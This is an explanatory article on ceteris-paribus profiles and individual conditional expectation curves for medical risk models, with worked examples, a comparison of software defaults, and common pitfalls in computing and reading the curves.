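# Ceteris-paribus profiles: how one patient's predicted risk varies with one numeric input

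## What does a ceteris-paribus profile show?

A ceteris-paribus profile is a curve that shows how a prediction model's output for one patient varies as one input changes and all the others stay the same. The Latin phrase means "other things being equal". A prediction model is a rule, fitted to data from past patients (its development data), that turns information about a new patient into a predicted risk. The predicted risk is an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the patient has a disease or will have some later outcome. The model's inputs are the pieces of information it uses, such as age or blood pressure, which many papers call "features", "predictors" or "variables".

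To make a ceteris-paribus profile, someone runs the model repeatedly on the same patient's data, changing only one input, such as blood pressure, and plots the predicted risks. A simple scoring chart makes this curve unnecessary, because anyone can look up how many points each age band adds. But many models in use today have no such chart. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds, and a person could read every tree without learning what one patient's predicted risk would be at a blood pressure of 150.

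### Reading one curve

In *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) use a data set of 270 patients with 13 inputs each, including age, resting blood pressure, type of chest pain and a count of major heart vessels from an X-ray examination. They fitted a random forest to 80% of the patients and kept the other 54 to examine how the model behaves. The first of these 54 is 56 years old and has a resting blood pressure of 130, and the model predicts a 66% risk of heart disease for this patient.

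The patient's blood-pressure profile shows resting blood pressure on the horizontal axis and predicted risk on the vertical axis. By convention, a dot marks the patient's actual blood pressure and predicted risk, here 130 and 0.66. The line passes through the dot because entering the patient's actual blood pressure returns the original prediction. The line's height at another value, such as 150, is the risk the same random forest would predict if blood pressure were 150 instead of 130 and the other twelve inputs were unchanged. The vertical distance between that point and the dot is the change in predicted risk. For this patient, the already high predicted risk rises further as blood pressure increases.

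Only the dot shows the predicted risk for the real patient. Every other point on the line shows the prediction for a hypothetical record, made by changing one number in the patient's record, but the line is drawn the same way throughout. The plot also doesn't show whether the patient turned out to have heart disease, and the curve would be the same either way.

So the curve answers a narrow question: what risk would this model give if only this input were different? The answer depends on the model as much as on the patient. *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus*, a chapter of an online book about predicting death after Covid infection, makes this plain by drawing four age profiles for one man, Steve, who is 76 and has cardiovascular disease. Each profile comes from a different model. One of the four is so simple that a reader can draw its profile by hand. *Step 0. Hello model!* builds it from a table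 by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which lists how many times likelier each age group was to die than children aged 5 to 17. The model multiplies that ratio by a baseline risk of 0.003%. For the older ages this gives:

| Age entered into the model | Ratio to ages 5–17 | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 50–64 | 400 | 1.2% |
| 65–74 | 1,100 | 3.3% |
| 75–84 (includes Steve's own age) | 2,800 | 8.4% |
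| 85 and over | 7,900 | 23.7% |

Steve's profile under this model is a staircase. His dot is on the 8.4% step, which stays flat until age 85, where the predicted risk jumps to almost three times that level. Since the model uses only age, every other patient has the same staircase, with the dot at that patient's age.

The other three models, a decision tree and two random forests, were trained on patient records. The forest in *Step 4. Plant a forest* was trained on records of 10,000 artificial patients, built to mirror relations in real Polish data, with seven inputs each. In these three models, the predicted risk rises steeply from around age 60 and soon reaches very high values. The four curves differ most at the oldest ages. Steve's other inputs are the same in all four, so the differences come entirely from the models, and a profile without its model's name is close to meaningless.

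### How it differs from partial dependence, SHAP and LIME

Three other methods often appear beside the profile, sometimes in the same figure, and they answer different questions.

A partial dependence plot averages the profiles of all patients in a data set, so it shows how the model's average prediction changes with the input, but not how any one patient's does. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, splits one patient's prediction into contributions from each input that add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few inputs, to the original model's predictions for made-up patients similar to the real one.

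Among the 54 test patients, Wright and colleagues found some whose predicted risk falls as blood pressure rises from about 100, and others whose risk rises. The 56-year-old's profile shows that this patient is in the second group, which an average over both groups would not reveal. In the SHAP result for the same prediction of 66%, the vessel count contributed most and the blood pressure of 130 contributed almost nothing. This is compatible with the patient's profile, which rises at blood pressures above 130, because SHAP concerns the value the patient has and the profile covers values the patient doesn't have. Someone who saw only the SHAP result might therefore wrongly conclude that the model makes little use of this patient's blood pressure. Wright and colleagues tentatively suggest that blood pressure could matter more to this patient's prediction if it were higher.

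Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, applied all three patient-level methods to one person, "Patient 22", using a random forest and a larger heart-disease data set of 1,189 people. SHAP gave the type of chest pain the largest downward contribution to Patient 22's low predicted risk, 0.15 on the probability scale. LIME gave it only 0.02, well behind the absence of angina during exercise, at 0.13. The ceteris-paribus profile showed that Patient 22's predicted risk rises sharply if the entry for chest pain changes from type 3 (pain unrelated to the heart) to type 4 (no symptoms). The SHAP and LIME lists can't show this rise, because type 4 isn't what the patient has.

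Profiles are less convenient than SHAP or LIME for comparing inputs, because each profile covers only one. A reader who wants to know which of 11 or 13 inputs drove a prediction would have to look through that many plots, whereas SHAP and LIME show the inputs side by side. *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends profiles as a complement to SHAP and LIME, because a set of contributions does not show how sensitive the prediction is to a change in an input.

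### Where the method and its names come from

Plots of the average curve came before plots of individual curves. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed the average version, called the partial dependence plot, in 2001. He devised it for gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding up many small decision trees, but *Step 7. Partial Dependence and Accumulated Local Effects* notes that it works for any kind of model.

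Averaging can hide opposite effects because they cancel out. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose steeply with one input for about half the cases and fell just as steeply for the rest, depending on the sign of a third variable. They fitted a gradient boosting model, and its partial dependence plot was nearly flat, as if the input hardly mattered. When they drew a separate line for each case instead of averaging, the lines fell into two clear groups, one rising and one falling. They named this figure an individual conditional expectation plot, or ICE plot, and marked each case's observed value with a point on its line. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2013 and in the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* in 2015. It names one close forerunner, a method from 2000 by Plate and co-workers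 that also plotted predictions input by input, but only for neural networks and without readily available software.

Goldstein and colleagues needed many lines to understand a whole model, while Przemyslaw Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski focused on the single line. Their textbook, *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021), uses it to explore a model around one observation. An early online version of the chapter, *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, stresses that the "what-if" concerns the model. For example, a profile for a lung-cancer survival model shows how the model's result changes when somebody alters the treatment entry. Estimating how survival itself would change requires a causal model.

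Strictly, a profile is one curve and an ICE plot is a collection of them, as Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) define them in *midr*. For example, an ICE plot of cervical cancer risk by age has one line for each woman in the data, and each line is that woman's profile. Many writers also call the single line an "ICE curve". A third name, "What-If Plots", appears as an alternative title in *Ceteris Paribus Profiles*, the manual for an R package by Biecek.

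Salami, Koech and colleagues (2026) drew profiles for individual HIV patients in *Prediction of First and Multiple Antiretroviral Therapy Interruptions*. They used the records of 621,115 people in Kenya who had started treatment between 2017 and 2023 to build models that predict who will stop collecting their drugs. "Patient C" had interrupted treatment at least once and returned to care. The earlier interruption was entered in the model as lasting between one and six months, and the patient's risk score was 2.43, compared with an average of about 0.8. According to the profiles, the score would rise if the patient missed an appointment or received less than the current six months of drugs at a time, and would not change under a different arrangement for delivering care. Unlike the blood-pressure curve, these plots have a bar for each possible value, because the inputs are categories, and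 they show a relative score, not a probability. As with the curve, each profile varies one input while holding the others fixed, and a dot marks the patient's own value.

### What "conditional expectation" promises

The name "individual conditional expectation" implies more than the other two. A conditional expectation is the average of some quantity among everyone who shares certain characteristics. If the quantity is 1 for people with heart disease and 0 for people without it, the average is the proportion who have the disease. If a thousand patients had exactly the 56-year-old's record except for a blood pressure of 150, and 700 of them had heart disease, the conditional expectation at 150 would be 0.70. The name suggests that the curve's height at 150 is that number.

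It is an estimate of that number, and Goldstein and colleagues call their lines "estimated conditional expectation curves". The estimate is good only if the model is right, or nearly right, for patients like this one. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) gives reason to doubt that this is usually the case. The researchers trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer, varying the sample of patients, the modelling choices, and how and where the data arose, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. Larger samples reduced the disagreement between estimates for a given patient that was due to chance in the sampling, but the disagreement due to modelling choices and differences between populations remained large. Each model would produce a profile for each patient, but at most a few of these profiles could be close to the true proportions in any one population,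 and a reader can't tell from the plot which ones are.

The other requirement is that such patients exist. If nobody with the 56-year-old's other characteristics ever has a resting blood pressure of 200, there is no proportion for the curve to estimate at 200. The model still returns a number there, because a random forest will process any record it is given. *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) lists as a known limitation of ICE curves that substituting values can create combinations of inputs that the development data never contained, which may bias the curve where data are sparse.

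The name "ceteris-paribus profile" implies less, because it describes only how the curve is produced. The "other things" held equal are the model's other inputs. If the 56-year-old takes a drug for high blood pressure but the model has no input for medication, the calculation doesn't include the drug, so the profile neither holds it constant nor changes it.

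## How is the profile computed for one patient?

Drawing a profile takes no new data, and the model stays exactly as it is. Write f for the prediction model, x for the patient's record and j for the input to vary. The profile is the function

h(z) = f(x with input j set to z),

where z runs over the values of interest. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* gives the same definition in slightly heavier notation.

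A computer can only evaluate h at a finite list of values, the grid. The procedure is short:

1. Choose the grid.
2. Copy the patient's row once for each grid value.
3. In the column for input j, overwrite each copy with its own grid value.
4. Run the fitted model on all the copies.
5. Plot each prediction against its grid value, join the points with straight lines, and add the dot for the real record.

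Many mistakes are visible in the table of copies, so it is worth checking before plotting. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* shows this table for Henry, a 47-year-old first-class passenger on the Titanic, using a random forest that predicts survival. The inputs in its six rows differ only in travel class. The predicted probability of survival is 24.6% in Henry's own row, 5.4% in the second-class copy and 45.4% in the deck-crew copy. A numeric input produces the same kind of table with more rows.

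Computing the profiles for one patient takes little computation. A model with 13 inputs and a grid of 101 values for each needs 1,313 predictions. An ICE plot takes more computation, because the algorithm that Goldstein and colleagues published evaluates every patient's curve at every patient's observed value of the input. For the 332 people in their diabetes example, a single input requires about 110,000 predictions.

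### A worked example

Suppose a logistic regression predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model and the patient here are invented, for the arithmetic only. Logistic regression adds up its terms as log-odds, the logarithm of risk divided by one minus risk:

log-odds = −9 + 0.08 × age + 0.9 (if there are signs of heart failure) + 0.02 × max(0, 120 − systolic pressure)

Systolic pressure is the higher of the two blood-pressure readings. The last term adds 0.02 for every unit below 120 and nothing at 120 or above.

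Patient A is 60, has signs of heart failure and a systolic pressure of 100. Her log-odds are −9 + 4.8 + 0.9 + 0.4 = −2.9, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^2.9), or 5.2%. For her age profile, only the age column changes:

| Age | Signs of heart failure | Systolic pressure | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | 100 | −3.7 | 2.4% |
| 60 (her own) | yes | 100 | −2.9 | 5.2% |
| 70 | yes | 100 | −2.1 | 10.9% |
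| 80 | yes | 100 | −1.3 | 21.4% |
| 90 | yes | 100 | −0.5 | 37.8% |

We compute her blood-pressure profile the same way, varying the blood-pressure column instead. Her predicted risk falls from 7.6% at a pressure of 80 to 5.2% at 100 and 3.6% at 120, and stays flat above 120.

### Choosing the grid

If we drew Patient A's age profile from only three points, at ages 50, 70 and 90, the straight line between the first two would pass through 6.7% at age 60. The model predicts 5.2% there, so her dot would be below the line. At age 80, the line would show 24.3% instead of 21.4%. Using more points reduces these errors, and including her own age among them makes the line pass exactly through her dot.

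The number of grid points matters more for models built from trees, because their predictions jump. Steve's predicted risk under the simple Covid model jumps from 8.4% to 23.7% at age 85. On a grid with points at 80 and 90 but none between them, that jump would look like a steady rise over ten years.

The points can be spaced evenly or by quantile. An evenly spaced grid draws the curve as finely where patients are rare as where they are common. A quantile grid puts roughly equal numbers of patients between neighbouring points, so it is fine where patients are common and coarse where they are rare. For example, if the 99th percentile of age is 92 and the oldest patient is 101, a grid of percentiles has no point between those ages, so the last nine years of the curve are a straight line between two predictions.

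Few people choose any of this by hand. They accept the software's defaults, and the defaults differ:

| Software and function | Grid points | Spacing | Range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ingredients (R), `ceteris_paribus` | at most 101 | quantiles | smallest to largest value |
| DALEX (R), `predict_profile` | at most 101 | even | smallest to largest value |
| scikit-learn (Python), `partial_dependence` | at most 100 | even | 5th to 95th percentile |
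| pdp (R), `partial` | at most 51 | even | smallest to largest value |
| ICEbox (R), `ice` | every distinct value in the data | as observed | smallest to largest value |

The packages in the first two rows are related. DALEX calls ingredients to compute the profile, but their default grid spacings differ. *Effects and Importances of Model Ingredients*, Biecek and Baniecki's manual for ingredients 2.3.1, gives quantiles as the default. RDocumentation's *predict_profile*, for DALEX 2.5.3, has "uniform" in the function's definition, although its description of the argument gives quantiles as the default. Setting the spacing explicitly avoids this ambiguity. In ingredients, the option that adds the patient's own value to the grid is off by default, so a dot slightly off the line doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong with the model.

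Of the five, only scikit-learn cuts off the ends of the input's range by default. According to scikit-learn's *partial_dependence*, the grid runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, and the release notes in *Version 1.9* (2026) list no change to this. About one patient in ten has a value outside the curve's range. This is defensible because there is little data at the ends, but a reader may assume that the curve covers the full range of the data.

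When an input has fewer distinct values than the grid has points, however, the code uses all the distinct values instead of cutting the range at percentiles. This rule appears in ordinal_xai, a package with a modified copy of scikit-learn's grid routine. Age in whole years usually has fewer than 100 distinct values, so its curve extends to the age of the oldest patient. A laboratory result with two decimals can easily have more than 100, in which case its curve stops at the 5th and 95th percentiles. One figure can therefore show the full range of one input and a trimmed range of another without marking the difference.

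The scikit-learn function builds its grid from the data the user supplies, so supplying only Patient A's row produces a grid with one value and a profile with one point. Supplying the whole data set fixes the grid, but her curve may not be plotted. According to scikit-learn's *PartialDependenceDisplay*, the plotting function by default draws at most 1,000 individual curves, chosen at random. Since version 1.7, users can supply their own list of values, which replaces both the percentile limits and the number of points. This is the simplest way to get one patient's profile over a range chosen on clinical grounds.

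Other packages trim the ends of the grid only on request, or trim them at different percentiles. R-universe's *Introduction to pdp* presents quantiles as a way to keep the grid "inside the bulk of the data". By default, that option uses the nine deciles from 10% to 90%, according to the function's definition in R-universe's *Package 'pdp'*. A user who chooses it only to change the spacing therefore also gets a grid that leaves out the range of the lowest and highest tenths of patients and has fewer than half as many points. The R package hstats drops values outside the 1st and 99th percentiles before it builds its grid, according to R Project's *ice {hstats}*.

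### Risk or log-odds, centred or not

The same predictions can form a different shape depending on the scale of the vertical axis. On the risk scale, Patient A's age profile bends upwards, because ten more years add 2.8 percentage points between 50 and 60 but about 16 between 80 and 90. On the log-odds scale, it is a straight line, because every year adds 0.08. The log-odds scale is closer to how this model works inside, but a patient or doctor would use the risk scale to weigh a decision, and few people can interpret a log-odds of −2.9 without converting it.

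Software doesn't always plot risk on the vertical axis. scikit-learn uses predicted probabilities where the model provides them and otherwise uses the "decision function", a raw score. Its fast method for average curves always uses the raw score and can't produce individual curves. If the partial dependence plot and the individual profiles for a gradient boosting classifier are computed in separate calls, the first may therefore show log-odds and the second probabilities. In pdp, the option to use probabilities is off by default. Values below 0 or above 1 on the vertical axis are a warning sign, but a raw score can also stay between 0 and 1.

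Centring a curve means subtracting its height at one reference value from every point, so the curve is zero at that value. If the reference is age 50, Patient A's centred profile is 0 at 50, +2.8 points at 60 and +35.3 points at 90. Goldstein and colleagues introduced centring for figures with many curves, where differences in starting level make differences in shape hard to see. They found the plots easiest to read when the reference was the smallest or largest observed value.

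For a single patient, the patient's own value seems a better reference. Each point on the curve then shows the change from the patient's actual prediction. If the curve is centred at an extreme instead, such as the smallest value, a large error in the prediction there shifts the whole curve up or down, because that prediction is subtracted from every point. Centring at any value hides the level of risk, which most people would want to know. A rise of three percentage points could be from 1% to 4% or from 40% to 43%.

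The choice of scale also matters for centring. A second invented patient is identical to Patient A but has no signs of heart failure. Between ages 50 and 90, this patient's predicted risk rises by 18.8 percentage points, from 1.0% to 19.8%, while Patient A's rises by 35.3 points. If the two curves are centred on the risk scale, they spread apart as if age affected the patients differently. They coincide when centred on the log-odds scale, because the model adds the same 3.2 to both patients' log-odds over this age range.

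### Plotting the slope

A slope plot shows how fast the prediction changes at each value of the input. For Patient A, the slope is 0.4 percentage points per year at age 60 and 1.9 at age 90. On the log-odds scale, the slope is 0.08 per year at every age, so the plot is a flat line.

A logistic regression's profile has a slope at nearly every point, but a random forest's profile has no useful slope because it consists of flat stretches, where the slope is zero, and jumps, where it is undefined. In the house-price example in R-universe's *Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves*, the first six grid values for one record all give the same prediction, 24.08.

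Software therefore smooths the curve before estimating the slope, and the amount of smoothing affects the result. Goldstein and colleagues originally used the supersmoother. The current manual, *Package {ICEbox}*, lists the Savitzky-Golay filter as the default because it is much faster. Here the filter fits a quadratic to a window of neighbouring points and takes the quadratic's slope. By default the window covers 30% of the grid. On an evenly spaced grid from age 30 to 90, that is about 18 years, so a sudden jump at 65 appears in the slope plot as a hump from roughly 56 to 74. For a forest, the slope plot can show the region where predictions change fastest, but the unsmoothed profile is better for finding the exact age of a threshold.

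### Inputs that can't simply be overwritten

Most of the practical errors arise in the third step of the recipe, overwriting one column. The simplest case is an input that the analyst calculated from others. Someone who is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 80 kg has a body mass index of 27.7. If the model uses weight, height and body mass index, and the analyst changes only the weight to 100 kg, the index stays at 27.7 when it should be 34.6. The model still returns a prediction for this contradictory record, but the profile shows only part of how the model uses weight.

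The same error could occur with Patient A's model. Suppose the data table has one column for systolic pressure and a precomputed column for the number of units below 120, and the model uses only the second. Changing systolic pressure from 100 to 120 should lower her predicted risk from 5.2% to 3.6%, but unless the analyst recalculates the second column, the prediction for every copy stays at 5.2%. The flat profile would suggest that the model ignores blood pressure. The analyst can prevent this by treating the calculation as part of f, so that everything derived from the raw measurement is recalculated after each change and before the prediction.

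Many models use scaled or otherwise transformed inputs, and the transformation can differ between models fitted to the same data. For instance, scikit-learn's official example, *plot partial dependence.rst*, builds one preprocessor for a neural network and another for gradient boosting. The grid should therefore contain untransformed ages, and each copy of the patient's record should go through all the preprocessing steps before the model makes a prediction. If an analyst feeds raw ages into a model fitted to standardised ones, the model treats 60 as 60 standard deviations above the mean.

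A subtler version of this error is to standardise the copies with their own mean and standard deviation instead of those from the development data. Patient A's pressure is 100 in every copy, so its standard deviation would be zero and standardising it would require division by zero. Her age would be standardised against the grid of ages, whose average depends only on the range chosen for the plot.

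When an input takes only whole numbers, an evenly spaced grid may include values no patient can have, such as 1.4 major heart vessels. At 1.4, a logistic regression returns a risk between those for one and two vessels, while a forest returns the prediction for either one or two, depending on where its trees split. For counts like this, the grid should contain only the values that occur.

The other problem arises when a column in the data table stores only whole numbers. The software can then cut a grid value of 212.6 to 212, so the plot shows at 212.6 a prediction the model made for 212. scikit-learn's *Version 1.7* (2025) prevents this because its partial dependence function no longer accepts numeric columns stored as integers. Users have to convert them to decimal numbers first, preferably before fitting the model.

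### When the patient was in the development data

A flexible model's prediction for a patient in its development data partly reproduces that patient's own outcome. In a random forest, each tree normally learns from a random resample of the development data, and any given patient is in about 63% of the resamples. Suppose the trees grow until every final group contains a single patient. If the patient died, every tree that learned from that patient predicts death, so the predicted risk is at least about 63% regardless of the other patients' records. As the grid value moves away from the patient's own, more of these trees place the altered record in another patient's group, and the curve falls. This memorization produces a peak around the dot for a patient who died and a dip for a survivor. The effect is weaker in forests with larger final groups.

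Goldstein and colleagues drew their curves for the data they used to fit the model, which is reasonable when the aim is to see what the model has learned. Wright and colleagues avoided the problem by explaining only patients they had kept out of the fitting. A third approach is available when there are too few patients to leave any out of the development data.

*Personalized Risk Analysis to Improve the Psychological Resilience of Women Undergoing Treatment* (Manikis, Simos and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool to identify women at risk of poor mental health after a breast cancer diagnosis. The researchers enrolled 706 women at five cancer centres in Italy, Finland, Israel and Portugal, and followed 537 of them for 12 months. By then, 107 had anxiety and depression scores above the threshold for a poor outcome. To draw each participant's profiles, the researchers used a random forest with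 20 inputs, trained on the remaining participants so that her own outcome could not affect her curves. They rescaled the inputs for the model but plotted them on their original scales, with a blue dot at the score each woman had reported.

One woman, correctly predicted to do well, had a depression score of 0.286 at three months, on a scale from 0 to 3. Her predicted risk rises substantially if that score increases to 0.6. It also rises if her emotional functioning, scored from 0 to 100, drops from 83 to about 60. For another woman, correctly predicted to do badly, a depression score of 0.6 was enough to put her predicted risk above 0.90 with all other inputs fixed.

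Because the method leaves out one woman at a time, each woman's curve comes from a slightly different model, and none of these is quite the model that the tool would use for a new patient. With over 500 women, the differences should usually be small, and they seem well worth accepting to avoid computing a woman's curve with a model trained on her own data.

The heights of these curves need more caution than the method of leaving women out. Manikis and colleagues trained each tree on equal numbers of women with good and poor outcomes, although only 20% of the women had a poor one. This balancing helps a model find the rarer group, but it also raises the predictions. If it were the only distortion, an output of 0.90 would correspond to a risk of about 69%, and an output of 0.50 to about 20%. The researchers label the vertical axis as a prediction probability, but in their methods they call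 the prediction "a continuous metric of class membership", which is the safer reading.

### When the model predicts survival over time

Some models predict when an event will happen as well as whether it will. For one patient, such a survival model returns a whole curve: the risk of having died by day 500, by day 1,000 and so on. The recipe for the profile stays the same, but each copy of the record now yields a curve instead of a number. The profile has two arguments,

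h(z, t) = predicted risk by time t with input j set to z,

and someone has to decide how to get it onto a flat page. One option is to draw a separate curve over time for each of a few grid values. The other is to fix a time horizon, such as five years, and plot the risk at that horizon against the input, which gives an ordinary profile.

rOpenSci's *PD and ICE curves with ORSF* works through both kinds of output with a survival forest fitted to 276 people with a liver disease, 111 of whom had the event. The varied input is bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. For the last person in the table, with bilirubin set to 7.25, the forest predicts these risks:

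| Time since the start | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 21% |
| 1,500 days | 36% |
| 2,000 days | 49% |
| 2,500 days | 57% |
| 3,000 days | 62% |

Those five numbers all belong to one grid value. In the same person's profile at a fixed horizon of five years, the predicted risk is 35% at a bilirubin of 5 and 45% at 7.25. Adding more horizons takes little extra computation.

This software also lets the user choose between predicting with all the trees, including those trained on the person in question, and predicting with only the "out-of-bag" trees, whose resamples left that person out. The numbers above use all the trees, so they partly reflect the person's own outcome. The out-of-bag method achieves much the same as the approach in the breast cancer study, without fitting a new forest for each person.

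A built-in check also limits the range to bilirubin values up to the 90th percentile, so the worked example switches the check off to draw curves up to 10. The automatic grid has only five values, from 0.60 to 7.25, which is enough for a table but coarse for a curve.

The choice of horizon can make an input look more or less important than it is. For the first person in the same data, with bilirubin at 0.60, the lowest value on the automatic grid, the forest predicts a risk of 59% by day 500 and 92% by day 2,500. From there, the profile can rise by at most 41 points at day 500 and 8 points at day 2,500, however strongly the model uses bilirubin.

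How much a single horizon leaves out also depends on the type of model. In a standard Cox model, the most common kind of survival regression, every patient's survival curve is the same baseline curve raised to some power. The curves for two grid values therefore never cross, and the value with the higher risk at one year also has the higher risk at five. Curves from a survival forest can cross, so a profile drawn at five years may rank the two values in the wrong order for the first year.

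## What does the shape of the curve say about the model?

Where the development data contain plenty of patients, the shape of a profile depends on what the model learned from those patients and on which shapes its type of formula can produce. For example, a decision tree produces steps even if the true risk rises smoothly, while a plain logistic regression can't reproduce a sudden jump in risk because its curve is always smooth.

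### Level and slope

The steepness of the curve depends partly on the patient's predicted risk. In a logistic regression, the slope at any point is β × p × (1 − p), where β is the input's coefficient and p is the predicted risk at that point. The slope is greatest at a risk of 50%, where it equals β/4. In the invented heart attack model, age has a coefficient of 0.08, so no patient's predicted risk can rise by more than 2 percentage points per year of age. Patient A would not reach a 50% risk until age 96, so almost all of her age profile is on the lower part of an S-shaped curve, where it bends upwards. That bend comes from converting log-odds to risk, not from a special effect of old age in the model.

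Lu, Swisher and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions*, trained several types of model to tell malignant from benign breast masses. They had data on 698 masses, each with nine features of the cell nuclei scored from 1 to 10, and used 70% of the masses for training. One malignant mass from the other 30% had a cell shape score of 5. With the published coefficients, the logistic regression gives this mass log-odds of −0.04, or a 49% probability of malignancy. Each extra point for cell shape adds 0.23 to the log-odds, so the profile rises from 28% at a score of 1 to 75% at a score of 10. The profile is almost a straight line because this mass is in the middle of the S-shaped logistic curve, where the curve is nearly straight.

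Both models' curves are straight lines on the log-odds scale. Redrawing a curve on that scale is the simplest way to check whether a bend comes from how the model uses the input or only from the patient's level of risk.

### Bends, steps and flat stretches

A logistic regression's curve can bend on the log-odds scale only if the analyst includes a term that allows it, usually a spline. A spline divides the input's range at points called knots and fits a separate piece on each interval. The simplest version is a hinge, a term that is zero on one side of its knot and a straight line on the other. Patient A's blood-pressure term is a hinge with its knot at 120. Smoother splines join curved pieces, so the bend is gradual. Analysts often choose the knots in advance, in which case the location of the bend is only a rough guide to where the risk changes.

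In one of Lu and colleagues' models, the fitting procedure selected the knots, placing hinges for cell size at scores of 2 and 3. The model also includes products of some hinges, so the slope for one feature depends on another. The malignant mass had a bare nuclei score of 1 (bare nuclei are nuclei that have lost the rest of their cell). According to the listed terms, each point of cell size above 3 adds 0.20 to this mass's total, but would add only 0.04 if its bare nuclei score were 2 or more.

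Decision trees produce steps because they compare inputs with cut-offs. The tree in the same study classifies a mass as malignant only if cell size and bare nuclei both score at least 2. For the malignant mass, the bare nuclei profile jumps from benign to malignant at 2. The mass has a bare nuclei score of 1, so the tree predicts "benign" at every cell size and the cell size profile is flat. Cell size is one of only two features the tree uses, but someone who looked only at this flat profile might conclude that the tree ignores it.

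The trees in a random forest have slightly different cut-offs, so the forest's profile usually rises in many small, irregular steps. A single large step means that many trees have a cut-off at nearly the same value.

Some large steps do reflect something in the data. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for them in the mortality of hospital patients with pneumonia, using records from 1989. Their model adds up one curve per input on the log-odds scale, and each curve comes from boosted trees, which can capture jumps. They found these shapes:

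| Input | Shape of the curve for risk of death |
|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function) | rises steeply from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays level up to 80 |
| Systolic blood pressure | jumps as pressure drops below 80 |
| Serum creatinine (another measure of kidney function) | falls above 5 mg/dL, although kidney function is worse there |

Biology alone would probably produce smoother curves. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the jumps to treatment, because doctors intervene at round numbers and patients just past a threshold get care that patients just short of it don't. To distinguish these jumps from the ordinary steps of a tree model, they test whether a jump fits the observed deaths better than a straight line through the same region. In later intensive-care data, the jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the years, but one at 80 persisted.

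Neural networks usually produce smooth profiles. In the classic design, each hidden unit applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results. Before any final conversion to a probability, the profile for one input is a constant plus several S-curves. The patient's other inputs shift each S-curve left or right, so a threshold can be at a different value for each patient. Many newer networks use hinge functions instead, so their profiles are straight pieces joined at bends. For the malignant breast mass, Lu and colleagues' network predicts a higher probability of cancer as the cell shape score increases, much as the logistic regression does.

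A flat stretch is the easiest shape to misread because it has many possible causes. The model may not use the input, or may use it only outside that range, as with Patient A's blood pressure above 120. Another input may block its effect, as in the tree. Lu and colleagues also warn that regularised models, which shrink coefficients to avoid overfitting, can drop a clinically important input. A low-risk patient's curve can also look flat on the risk scale even when the model uses the input strongly. At a predicted risk of 0.5%, a coefficient of 0.08 adds only about 0.04 percentage points per year, which is invisible on an axis from 0 to 100%. Over ten years, however, the risk more than doubles.

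### Parallel curves and interactions

An interaction means that the effect of one input on the prediction depends on the value of another. If a model has no interactions involving input j, all patients' profiles for j are parallel on the scale where the model adds up its terms. The proof is short. On that scale, the prediction is

a(value of input j) + b(all the other inputs),

where a and b can be any functions. When input j is set to z, Patient A's profile is a(z) + b(A's other inputs) and Patient B's is a(z) + b(B's other inputs). Subtracting one from the other removes a(z). What remains is b(A's other inputs) − b(B's other inputs), which doesn't depend on z, so the vertical distance between the curves is the same everywhere.

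The reverse is also true. If the profiles are parallel for every possible combination of the other inputs, then each one equals a reference patient's profile, a(z), plus a constant that depends only on the other inputs, so the model has the form above.

On the risk scale, curves can spread apart without an interaction, as the centred age curves did. Patient B has no signs of heart failure and a systolic pressure of 120, and the same invented model gives these predictions:

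| Age | Patient A: log-odds | Patient A: risk | Patient B: log-odds | Patient B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −2.9 | 5.2% | −4.2 | 1.5% |
| 70 | −2.1 | 10.9% | −3.4 | 3.2% |
| 80 | −1.3 | 21.4% | −2.6 | 6.9% |

From age 60 to 80, both women's predicted log-odds rise by 1.6, and they differ by 1.3 at every age. On the risk scale, Patient A's risk rises by 16.2 percentage points and Patient B's by only 5.4. In relative terms, Patient B's increase is larger, because her risk becomes 4.7 times as high and Patient A's 4.1 times. Whether age matters more for one woman than for the other therefore depends on the scale, even though the model contains no interaction.

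Padmanabhan and colleagues give the common rule that parallel lines indicate an additive effect, while diverging or crossing lines indicate interactions. A reader who applied the rule about diverging lines to a risk axis would wrongly conclude that age and heart failure interact in this model.

Two patterns are more reliable signs of an interaction. If two patients' curves cross, or if one rises between two values of the input while the other falls, the model has an interaction on every scale that preserves the order of the risks. If there were no interaction on one of these scales, the curves would be a constant distance apart on it, so they would never cross and would always rise or fall together.

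The choice of scale is less obvious for models built from trees. Boosted trees for a yes-or-no outcome usually add up on the log-odds scale, and if each tree uses only one input, the profiles are exactly parallel on that scale. A random forest averages its trees' predicted risks, but the way the trees are grown doesn't make the inputs' effects add up on any scale. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) follow the convention of using log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes whatever the model, and mention that researchers disagree even about how to define an interaction.

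### When the average is flat and the individual curves are not

The simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, in which averaging hid two opposite effects, is the classic example of an interaction that survives any change of scale. The paper is now over a decade old, but the point doesn't depend on the software of the time. They generated the data from the formula

Y = 0.2 X₁ − 5 X₂ + 10 X₂ × [1 if X₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + random noise,

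with each input spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and +5 otherwise, which is why the individual curves fell into two groups and their average was nearly flat.

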